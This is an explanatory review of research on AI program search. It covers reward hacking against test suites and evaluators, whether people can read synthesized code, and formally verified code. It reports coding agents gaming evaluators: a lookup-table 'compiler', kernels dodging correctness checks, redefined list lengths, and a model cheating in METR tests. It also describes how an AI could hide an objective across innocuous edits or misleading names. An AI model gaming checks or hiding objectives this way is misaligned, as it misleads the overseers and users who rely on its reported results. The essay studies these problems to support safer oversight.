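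All these experiments measure "true quality" with another reward model, so an answer that both models wrongly score highly counts as good. The experiments may therefore make search look safer than it would look if people checked the answers. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that are.

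### Coding agents with visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a suite of software tests in place of the learned evaluator. It has 30 tasks, each with a written specification, starter code and a reference solution. The tasks range in size from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000 lines.

The agent can see one set of tests and run it as often as it likes. These tests check features one at a time. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. A program that meets the specification should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

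$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the two pass rates.

A coding agent writes each version of the program, and an outer search decides which version it works on next. The study compared three outer searches:

| Strategy | What the agent works on next | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | The most promising version in a branching tree | The version with the best visible score |
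| Linear | The latest version | The last version |
| Autoresearch | A single chain of revisions | The best version so far, by visible score |

Everyone who wrote the study works at the company Weco AI, and three of them also co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, one of the methods the study compares. They therefore have an interest in AIDE, though their most striking example of gaming comes from it.

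Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got nearly identical visible scores under all three strategies, with gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex got its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, an open-source agent that the researchers ran with several models, had its largest gap with AIDE. No strategy was consistently safer. More capable models had smaller gaps, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the underlying model's ability mattered more than the choice of strategy.

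The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, never disappeared as the search went on. With Codex and Claude Code, it grew late in the search, while with Autoresearch it stayed fairly flat. The worst cases matter more for safety, and at the 90th percentile the gap stayed high throughout and often grew with more steps. So a longer search didn't remove the badly gamed programs, and in several settings it made them worse.

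The 90th-percentile gap grows with the length of the reference solution, by 28 points per tenfold increase according to the paper's abstract and 27 according to its main text. The relationship is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

In one run, selection itself caused the problem. The task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

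### What the gap leaves unclear

The lookup table is plainly gaming, but deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. A programmer who ran out of time might leave the same bug. The gap between visible and hidden test scores therefore includes both gaming and failure to generalize.

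The gap between the visible and hidden scores can also grow while the program gets better. If the visible score rises from 60% to 95% and the hidden score from 50% to 70%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, but the second program is better on both scores. The C compiler run is stronger evidence of specification gaming than a widening gap, because its hidden score fell from 43% to zero.

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with optimizing for the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had used the visible tests to develop it, so optimizing for them can't explain the 14.5-point gap, which arose mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it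 should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking against the other test suite. It also suggests that SpecBench's hidden tests are harder in some respects.

They also gave agents more thorough visible tests, which should narrow the gap if agents fail only because the tests don't check for the right things. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. Better tests help when the agent can do the work but the old tests didn't reward it, and they don't help much if the work is beyond the agent.

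Even so, the gap matters to users because it shows how far a perfect test report overstates what the program can do. It is a less reliable measure of how much gaming the search causes.

### Exploits in GPU code and mathematics

An earlier Weco AI study, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, counted how often the visible score improved without a real improvement. In one part, agents rewrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. After 10 steps of search, the share of tasks with a visible speedup was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points.

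This is the most direct evidence that gaming grows with search, but some of these cases may be honest improvements too small to matter. A kernel that takes up 1% of a training job and becomes twice as fast makes the whole job only about 0.5% faster, which is easy to miss in a measurement. Other cases were real exploits, such as switching off calculations that training needs or writing code that works only for the array sizes in the test.

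The researchers tried having the model review its own search history for signs of gaming. When they triggered a review after every improvement in the visible score, the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of scheduling and packing tasks, the same method raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%. Even with self-review, the system's selection rule still rewards the visible score.

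In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves GPU kernels, had achieved very large speedups. Outside users tested the code and found that some of the speedups weren't real. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. A kernel that skips its work can be extremely fast, so selection will favour it if it can avoid the check.

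Mathematical evaluators can also leave gaps. Georgiev and colleagues found this with AlphaEvolve when an evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at every test point, yet it is negative everywhere in between. A random function is very unlikely to have this shape, but a search can reach it step by step if dipping below zero between the test points improves the score. A finer grid makes the exploit harder to find, while a proof that covers the whole interval rules it out.

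*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) describes an AlphaEvolve-style search, designed with such exploits in mind, that was used to speed up the training of a small language model. The evolving program could change almost anything, but the evaluator imposed its own training data, test data and test length on every run. It also replaced the program's loss function with a fixed one and prevented changes to the rules about which text the model could see. After about 900 programs, the search had cut the training time from the record of 175.2 seconds to 172.7 seconds.

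These locks also prevented the search from discovering a better loss function, and they don't cover everything. The database ranked programs by time per step multiplied by final loss, so a program that was 10% faster and had 5% more loss would rank higher, even if it didn't reach the required loss. Jin and colleagues therefore checked that requirement separately for each program.

### Evolution compared with independent sampling

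Evolutionary search builds on its best candidates, so it might find more exploits in the evaluator than independent sampling does. Most studies compare the two methods at an equal number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unfair because an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and keeps growing, so each candidate uses more tokens. In the paper's runs, an evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent one used 4,000 to 6,000.

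The IBM researchers analysed 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini writing the programs. They divided the best score from evolution by the best score from independent sampling, once for equal numbers of candidates and once for equal numbers of tokens. They also inspected winning programs to check whether the programs had actually done the assigned task.

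| Task | Evolution ÷ sampling, equal candidates | Evolution ÷ sampling, equal tokens | Runs whose best program failed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading points in a triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 0 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data cheaply | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 2 of 113 sent no data, 2 of 113 misstated the price |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 3 of 120 |
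| Scheduling language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22 of 120 |

The ratios cover the three methods and exclude exploits found by inspection. At equal cost, evolution was at most 5% better on four of the five tasks. The exception was the triangle problem, where small edits to a good program kept improving it.

This result doesn't always hold, however. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the two mathematical tasks gave similar results, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution scored 53% to 59% higher than sampling on the broadcasting task. The comparison also stops at the largest budget the independent samples could cover. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving, so a much longer search might widen the gap.

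So evolution sometimes optimizes harder than sampling for the same number of tokens, though often only slightly. Oved and colleagues compare best scores and don't measure how often each method games the evaluator, but their transaction-scheduling task offers a clue. Before inspection, one evolutionary method appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06. Its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted it. Once the researchers excluded such programs, the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.02.

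The same inspection didn't change the result for a method with no exploits among its winners. This suggests the best independent samples contained no exploits either, since removing them would have changed the comparison. But only three of the 120 runs were bad, and evolution produced three times as many candidates in total, so chance could explain the difference.

Evolution clearly spread an exploit once it had found one. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produced. The search had found the exploit early and with little compute, and a larger budget mostly produced more copies of it.

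### Telling search and evaluator apart

The last column of that table separates the effect of the evaluator from that of the search better than anything in SpecBench. With the same model, the same three methods and the same number of candidates per run, there were no exploited winners in 240 runs on the two mathematical tasks, but 22 of 120 winners on server scheduling had failed to do the job. The mathematical evaluators check that solutions are valid, for instance by rejecting any that puts a point outside the triangle, while the server evaluator accepted programs that handled 2% of requests. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the amount or kind of search probably doesn't explain the difference, since both were the same.

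More search therefore produces more gaming only if the evaluator gives top scores to bad candidates that the search can reach. If it does, more search makes the system more likely to find one. The kind of search also matters, because best-of-n has to find each exploit independently, while an evolutionary search can build up to one gradually and then fill its database with copies. This is a reason to worry more about evolutionary search at large compute budgets, but none of these studies compared the two methods' exploit rates with equal compute, using an inspection that neither search could influence.

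Removing search entirely wouldn't eliminate gaming, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests showed, but limiting search does limit how much gaming selection adds. To choose the limit, a developer needs a second, better evaluator, such as a set of hidden tests, that plays no part in selection. The developer should stop searching when scores on the hidden tests begin to fall. These tests stop being useful once they influence selection, which happens if the developer tries 50 search settings and keeps the one with the best hidden-test score.

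## Whether people can read and understand synthesized programs

Codex built a C compiler around a lookup table, and an engineer who opened the code would have seen the stored answers. Reading a program can reveal problems that don't show up in its scores, and nobody can read the weights of a large network this way. That is a safety reason to have AI write programs instead of doing the work itself. The benefit depends on whether people can follow the programs and whether they read them.

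### Building an AI from reviewed edits

In *Constructability*, a 2024 post, Segerie and Gédéon propose having language models write entire AI systems as ordinary code. Gradient descent changes a network's weights without any explanation. Segerie and Gédéon would replace each training step with a pull request, the standard way to propose an edit to shared software. The proposer submits the changed lines with a description, and the edit joins the main program only after a review.

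Their loop works like this:

1. Developers start with a simple program, which may call small neural networks for narrow tasks.
2. A language model writes an edit that adds a feature or corrects a mistake, and submits it as a pull request.
3. Language models review the edit, automatic tests check each module separately, and the system runs in simulation.
4. If the edit passes, it becomes part of the program, and the loop repeats.

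Segerie and Gédéon would audit the whole program before release, and the program wouldn't keep learning afterwards. They expect that only a powerful neural network could write the program, and they don't assume that this network is safe. They would confine it to a laboratory and release only the code.

Segerie and Gédéon expect a reader to be able to find the part of such a program that determines its goal. If a program that ranks job applicants had learned a rule against women, an engineer could delete the rule without retraining anything. The edit history would show when each rule was added and the reason its proposer gave. They describe all this as armchair reasoning, and they think their argument that the method would be safe is weaker than their argument that it would work.

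### How capable readable code can become

Segerie and Gédéon cite Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020, to show that plain code can reach superhuman performance. Between versions 1.0 and 10, many small, tested edits raised its rating from 2748 to 3528 Elo, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that 780-point lead, version 10 has an expected score of about 99% against version 1.0.

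However, Stockfish gets much of its strength from searching millions of positions a second. Someone who has read all 14,000 lines knows how it scores a position, but still has to run it to find out which move it will play. For any program that searches as it runs, the code shows the objective more clearly than it shows the behaviour. Chess also has simple rules and a board that a programmer can describe exactly, whereas nobody has exactly described what a cat looks like.

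Segerie and Gédéon accept that their plan depends on whether plain code, or code with small networks in it, can match large networks on tasks like the board game Go or image recognition. They roughly estimate that a broadly capable system might need 100 million lines of code, which they say is about the size of Apple's macOS. The estimate allows ten lines for each of about 10 million concepts, which is how many a person would know after learning one every minute for 20 years.

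Language models could probably write that much code, but a person reviewing 400 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need 125 years to read it. Segerie and Gédéon want language models to do most of the checking, along with very thorough tests. They cite SQLite, a widely used database with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. With a program that large, people would mostly be trusting tests and other models' reports, though they could read any part that worried them.

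### The flower recognizer

Segerie and Gédéon tried out part of the idea by building a program that recognizes one class of flower, mostly daisies, in photographs. In their scheme, a flower has a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head has petals around a disk. They trained a tiny network to recognize each part, and two smaller ones to combine the results.

| Recognizer | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
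| Petal | 960 | About 90% |
| Disk | 960 | About 90% |
| Leaf | 960 | About 90% |
| Stem | 960 | About 90% |
| Flower head, from petal and disk | 25 | 85% |
| Whole flower, from head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |
| Ordinary network, trained on whole images | About 1,000 | 92% |

Half of the test photographs showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. The composite program made three times as many errors as the ordinary network, despite having almost four times as many weights in total. In this case, dividing the task into parts that people have names for greatly reduced accuracy.

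The parts turned out to be interchangeable. When Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal recognizer with one trained separately on slightly different data, accuracy didn't noticeably drop. An engineer could therefore improve or replace one part without retraining the rest, which is essential if edits are to be small. The researchers had hoped that a language model would sort the image segments into petals, leaves and so on, but it was so unreliable that they sorted the segments by hand. They report accuracy for the recognizers but no results for the pull-request loop.

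### Names in code

Anyone can read that the flower program looks for petals around a disk, but "petal" is the name of a network with 960 weights. The name doesn't guarantee that the network detects petals, and it might respond to anything white and rounded. John Wentworth made a general argument of this kind in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

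His example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use the words that make the diagram look easy to understand. Someone could replace every label with a random string and get the same results, or use the same mathematics to describe how exercise and room temperature affect sleep.

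Wentworth takes interpreting a system to mean finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Naming a variable "tree" doesn't show that it tracks trees, and he argues that checking this is as hard for the variable as for an unnamed neuron. The name can also mislead people into thinking they already know what the variable tracks, a risk that unnamed neurons don't carry. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) earlier questioned the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not.

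*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program meant to crop photographs to show people holding baseball bats. The code has no test for holding, so it selects people who are `NextTo` a bat. This is usually good enough, but it would also select a spectator standing beside a bat that leans against a fence. A careful reader can spot this mistake because the name `NextTo` is accurate. If a programmer had called the same test `Holding`, the program would behave identically, but the mistake would be much harder to see.

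A commenter on Wentworth's post agreed with the point but thought the title went too far. The commenter argued that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but that people won't understand a model with either a trillion or a quadrillion. The commenter would have claimed only that systems built on logic or probability can also be giant inscrutable messes, and expected them to become so if researchers scaled them up to human-level AI.

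Another advantage of code is that an engineer can trace which values affect which results, even when the variable names don't reveal what the values represent. If an applicant's age never enters the calculation, the program can't use it directly. The program could still use the year of graduation as a proxy for age, so tracing provides useful but limited evidence.

### Things that search finds

Alex Flint gives a different reason for doubt in his 2020 essay *Search versus design*. As engineers build something, they keep dividing it into parts that each have a simple and accurate description, rather than waiting until it works to figure out how to explain it. For example, a programmer who has written a function to sort a list can forget how it works and remember only that it sorts. Flint calls this dividing factorization, and calls a part together with its description an abstraction layer.

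A search can build and test candidate programs without breaking them into separate parts. Flint asks the reader to imagine going through every valid Python program. Most would be too tangled to follow, so a search that doesn't reward clarity will usually find a tangled one.

Flint thinks this matters most when mistakes could do serious harm. Suppose someone trains a neural network to sort lists of whole numbers, and it gets every test right. Flint still wouldn't use it where one error could kill people, because the tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size. He would first take the network apart and work out what each piece does, which is possible if the design has good abstraction layers.

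Today's program search gets its candidates from a language model trained on code people wrote for one another, so Flint's picture of a search through all valid programs doesn't fit it very well. The model tends to divide its code into functions and add comments. The bin-packing rule FunSearch found is short and readable, though FunSearch's designers wrote the rest of the program. In longer programs, clutter can build up when candidates are selected by score alone, because a confusing edit that raises the score is kept.

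A language model can also write an explanation along with its code, but Flint insists that the explanation must be accurate. An evaluator that only runs the program can't check its comments. Flint describes a medical study in which researchers trained neural networks so that decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, would approximate their answers. The trees matched the networks on about 85% to 90% of cases, but they couldn't explain the networks' answers in the remaining cases, where doctors would most want an explanation.

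Flint would like researchers to automate design so that it can compete with search. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models need not be less accurate. With limited data, many models usually perform almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Finding the simple ones takes better algorithms, but that problem only has to be solved once. The flower recognizer is a partial counterexample, although its builders chose the parts by hand and didn't search for the best readable program.

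### Turning trained networks into code

If someone could convert a trained network into an equivalent program, developers could get the benefits of both networks and programs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates this for very small networks. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly. The network reads a list one item at a time and updates an internal state. MIPS simplifies the weights, looks for whole numbers or bits in the internal states, and searches for short formulas that produce the same updates.

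One of the resulting programs adds two binary numbers. It uses two variables, $a$ and $b$, and reads one digit from each number, $c$ and $d$, at every step:

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b + c + d > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Nobody labelled the variables, but anyone who remembers column addition can see that $a$ is the digit to write down and $b$ is the digit to carry. Readers can work out what the variables mean in a program this small without descriptive names, as we would expect from the reply to Wentworth.

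Another example supports Flint. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add up the last five numbers in a list, then extracted a program from it with and without the simplification step. Both programs use five variables, $a$ to $e$, and $x$ is the latest number:

| | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New value of $b$ | $b - c - d - e + x + 480$ | $a$ |
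| New value of $d$ | $e - b - x + 472$ | $c$ |
| Output | $483 - d$ | $a + b + c + d + e$ |

The program on the right passes each number along a row of five and adds them up. The one on the left does the same job in short, valid Python, but few readers would guess what it is for. So writing something as code doesn't make it understandable. The example also partly answers Flint, because an automatic procedure tidied the code after the search finished.

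MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already excluded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the figure measures only how well MIPS converts trained networks into programs. It succeeded on binary addition but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. Some networks were too noisy for MIPS to recover exact whole numbers, and MIPS couldn't handle others because they stored information as continuous quantities. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the same tasks by writing programs directly from examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, so the two approaches complemented each other in early 2024.

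One part of the method scales especially badly. When a network stores $b$ bits, its internal states form $2^b$ clusters, and MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A better algorithm could avoid trying them all. Michaud and colleagues left larger networks and transformers, the design language models use, to future work. Even the small Sokoban network is still only partly understood.

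### What mathematicians looked at

The best evidence on how people deal with evolved programs comes from the study of eleven mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed the participants, read their messages to the development team and logged their experiments. Some participants were skilled Python programmers, while others rarely wrote code.

The programs were often thousands of lines long. A run that produced 20,000 programs of 1,000 lines each would contain 20 million lines. Participants mostly judged progress without reading the code. They watched how the score changed over time, then looked at the mathematical objects the programs produced, such as sets of points, and at pictures of those objects. A language model wrote short summaries of each program's strategy, which were vague but helped participants decide which programs to examine more closely.

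Loopholes were common. One participant found that a program had created its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Bäuerle and colleagues describe several ways in which people caught or prevented such tricks:

- Before a run, a language model compared the setup with a list of known loopholes, and participants ran a quick test and looked at the results.
- Some added a second score, for example one that counted violations of the rules.
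- Participants often started with short runs, looked for cheating, corrected the evaluator and started again.
- They let promising runs continue to see whether simpler solutions with the same idea would appear.

The initial check caught many familiar loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search. One participant said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating.

Mathematicians can reasonably skip the code when they only need the object it produced. If a program finds a large set of points with no three in a line, anyone can check the set without understanding the program. But when the program itself is the product, as with a bin-packing rule, it has to handle items that haven't arrived yet, so inspecting its past results can't settle whether it is safe. Participants did read programs when they suspected the code contained a new mathematical idea and wanted to apply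 it elsewhere, which is closer to what a safety reviewer would need to do.

The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve, and were evaluating their own interface. They didn't measure how well participants understood the programs or how many loopholes went unnoticed. The study shows what experts choose to look at when they have far too much code to read, but not what they would have found by reading it.

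### Reading the search

People can also study the search that produced a program. The selection rule in an evolutionary system is ordinary code, and the system can store every candidate along with its parents. When a score jumps, an engineer can compare the program with its parent and see which lines changed. This could quickly reveal an exploit such as the redefined list length. Training a neural network gives no equivalent record, because each step changes a huge number of weights.

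The record of edits shows that an edit raised the score, but not why, and the language model that proposed the edit is still a neural network that nobody fully understands. A pull request in Segerie and Gédéon's scheme would include the model's reason for the change, but the edit might work for a different reason, and a test that only measures performance wouldn't reveal that.

### Programs that control machines

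Researchers often recommend programmatic policies, programs that choose the actions of a robot or game character, as readable replacements for neural networks. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) evolved such programs for two standard simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving a racing car. GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs in Python, with up to 2,000 requests per search. The programs performed about as well as networks trained with the same amount of practice by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

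This is more encouraging for readable code than the flower recognizer was, at least on simple control tasks. The lander and racing tasks differ in a way that matters for Wentworth's objection. The lander program receives eight numbers describing the lander's state, and the simulator's designers decided what each one means. The racing program must locate the track in an image made of 27,648 numbers. Its variable named "distance to the edge" could easily be wrong on an unusual stretch of road, and the code alone wouldn't show that.

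Each program in the search comes with a short written rationale and images of its behaviour. The language model uses these when it revises the program, and Hu and colleagues say this helps it detect failures, including cases where a policy exploits a bug to get unearned reward. But the search ranks programs by score alone, so a program that exploits a bug can rank above a version that doesn't.

Hu and colleagues call their policies transparent because they are Python programs with explanations in ordinary language, but their experiments measure performance and search efficiency. To test transparency, researchers would need to show people the programs and ask them to predict what the lander will do in a new situation, or to find a planted fault. They could measure how much the code helps by including a comparison group that sees only videos of the lander's behaviour.

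### Code that calls neural networks

The baseball-bat program also shows that a program can give the wrong answer even when its code is correct. In one photograph three people are holding bats, but the object detector misses the bat in the middle, so the program leaves out the person holding it. An engineer could not find the cause by reading the program, because the error comes from the detector's weights.

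The missed bat also causes trouble when a synthesizer is choosing a program. If the user supplies the three correct crops as an example, the right program fails to reproduce them, so the synthesizer rejects it. Barnaby and colleagues deal with this by having the detector return a set of possible answers that very probably includes the true one. Suppose a program counts the digits greater than 5 in a handwritten list, and the network reads the list as 3, then 0 or 8, then 6 or 9, then 7. The count is 2 or 3, so the synthesizer keeps the program if the user says the answer is 2.

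The system asks the user to label an image or give another example to help it choose between the remaining programs. It found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, after an average of about five rounds, while earlier methods found it in at most 65%. Barnaby and colleagues chose questions over code review partly because many users can't read programs. But finding the right program doesn't improve the detector, which can still miss a bat in another photograph.

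How much this matters for safety depends on the network. Segerie and Gédéon would allow only small networks trained on such narrow data that they are unlikely to have learned anything beyond their task. A petal recognizer with 960 weights has little capacity to form plans of its own. A program that relies on a large language model to make its decisions may be just as short and tidy, but reading it reveals little about what the system will do.

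### Whether a reader would notice a hidden objective

An objective is easiest to find when a program searches as it runs, because some part of the code has to score the options. If an evolved scheduling program contained a function that ranked plans by how much money they made, an engineer would have a good chance of noticing it. An objective is harder to find when it results from several rules together and no single line contains it.

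Suppose a clinic uses evolved code to decide the order in which it sees patients, and scores each version by the average waiting time. Over a few months the system proposes three edits:

1. Estimate the length of each visit from the number of illnesses the patient has.
2. See patients with short visits first.
3. At closing time, move anyone left to the next day's list and restart their waiting time.

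If the clinic is full every day, the three edits together may keep patients with several illnesses from ever seeing a doctor, while the average wait looks excellent. Nobody wrote an objective of avoiding the sickest patients, and someone who reviewed each edit separately would probably approve all three, because each has a sensible explanation. Seeing short visits first is a well-known way to reduce the average wait, and the clinic has to do something with the people left at closing time.

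This is a weakness of Segerie and Gédéon's proposal to review a program one edit at a time. A reviewer would be more likely to find the problem by asking which patients wait longest, or by simulating a month for someone with four illnesses. Readable code helps the reviewer choose which cases to simulate. After finding the fault, the reviewer can easily change the third rule, whereas a neural network that had learned the same behaviour would need retraining.

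An AI could hide an objective in the same way, by spreading it over edits that each look harmless. It could also give variables misleading names, or put the objective in the weights of a network that the code calls. Segerie and Gédéon adopt the working assumption that this kind of deliberate deception won't occur. That is a large omission, because their plan relies on a powerful network they don't trust to write the programs. The only way they know to rule out such deception is formal proof in very detailed simulations.

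Reviewers could check for misleading names with a test based on Wentworth's thought experiment. They would replace the names in a program with random strings, ask a second person to work out what each part does, and compare the answers with the original names. This would be practical for a function of 20 lines, but slow for a program of several thousand.

The mathematicians relied on scores, pictures and extra tests because the programs were too long to read. Those checks work well for catching a loophole that shows in the results, but they are much weaker at catching an objective that affects behaviour only in rare situations, because the test cases may never include those situations. Finding that kind of objective would require reading the program closely, which most AlphaEvolve users don't do.

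## Whether synthesized programs can be proved safe

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, so it can rule out rare faults that testing and reading would miss. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof. If the proof passes, users don't have to read the code or trust whoever wrote it.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, argue that proving systems safe is the only guaranteed way to control an AI more intelligent than people. Their central point is that an AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. People could therefore use a program written by an AI they don't trust if the program came with a valid proof of safety.

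### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. They divide the work of producing it into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
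4. Prove that the code meets it.

Under this proposal, people would write the specification, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. AI would then find a method, write the code and prove that it meets the specification. For tasks such as translation, machine learning already finds better methods than anyone knows how to code, but the methods are hidden in a network's weights. The hard steps today are writing the code and proving it correct. People have done both for seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with enormous effort.

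An AI can be allowed to write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. A checker can be small enough for people to examine all of it. One for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, has 300 lines of Python.

Finding a proof means searching an exponentially large set of candidates, while checking one is quick. A correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many candidates the search tries, so Turner's worry about long searches doesn't apply to the proofs themselves. The search can still exploit a theorem that requires less than its author meant.

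Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to help discover algorithms and write programs, but they don't expect the verified programs to be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Either an AI would write the code directly, or a second AI would study a trained network and convert what it had learned into code, as MIPS did for very small networks. They concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might need to be as capable as a person, so the method could arrive too late.

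They also argue that a missing proof is a danger. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI might find that way. The argument is sound for a formal description of a computer, but a proof that exists may still be too long to find. A memory of only 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, far too many to check one by one.

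*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and a large group that included Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out what a guarantee about an AI's effects would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. LeCun's planner also has a world model and a coded objective, but it only picks the best plan it finds, while a verifier has to rule out every unacceptable plan.

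### A sorting function with a missing clause

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification as "the output is in order":

$$\text{out}_i \le \text{out}_j \quad \text{whenever } i < j.$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the proof is easy and the checker rightly accepts it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because a list of zeros would pass. If the output may contain only numbers from the input, the program can repeat the smallest one. For the input 3, 1, 2, the possibilities look like this:

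| Output | In order | Right length | Only numbers from the input | Same count of each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missing clause is that every value $v$ must occur equally often in the input and the output:

$$\text{count}(v, \text{out}) = \text{count}(v, \text{in}) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

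Together with the first clause, this determines the output completely, but neither clause limits running time. A program that tries every possible ordering would meet both clauses, but at a billion orderings a second it could take 77 years to sort a list of 20 numbers.

Weak specifications are common in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a task about a heap, a structure that stores items so that a program can quickly remove the smallest. The AI must write the insert and remove operations and prove that removing every item produces a sorted list. That requirement alone would also allow an insert operation that throws every item away. The researchers inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models had given trivial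 solutions to some of the weak specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues consider this correct behaviour.

Specifications can also demand too much. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of larger programs, lets AI agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a given specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of similar benchmarks, warns that a proof may fail because of errors in the specification, the supplied program or other fixed parts of the task. Proofs of impossibility cannot reveal the flaw in the sorting specification, because programs can satisfy it. To find the missing clause, someone has to compare the specification with what its author wanted.

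### How well machines write verified code

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They tested nine models in three languages. Dafny and Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, pass most of the logical work to automatic solvers. In Lean, the model has to direct the proof in more detail. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

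| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The benchmark's headline figures come from the last column, so they overstate what a user with one model would have seen. Tegmark co-wrote the study. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Progress had been fast, however. On an older Dafny benchmark, which supplies the program and requires only the hints needed for its proof, the best single result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

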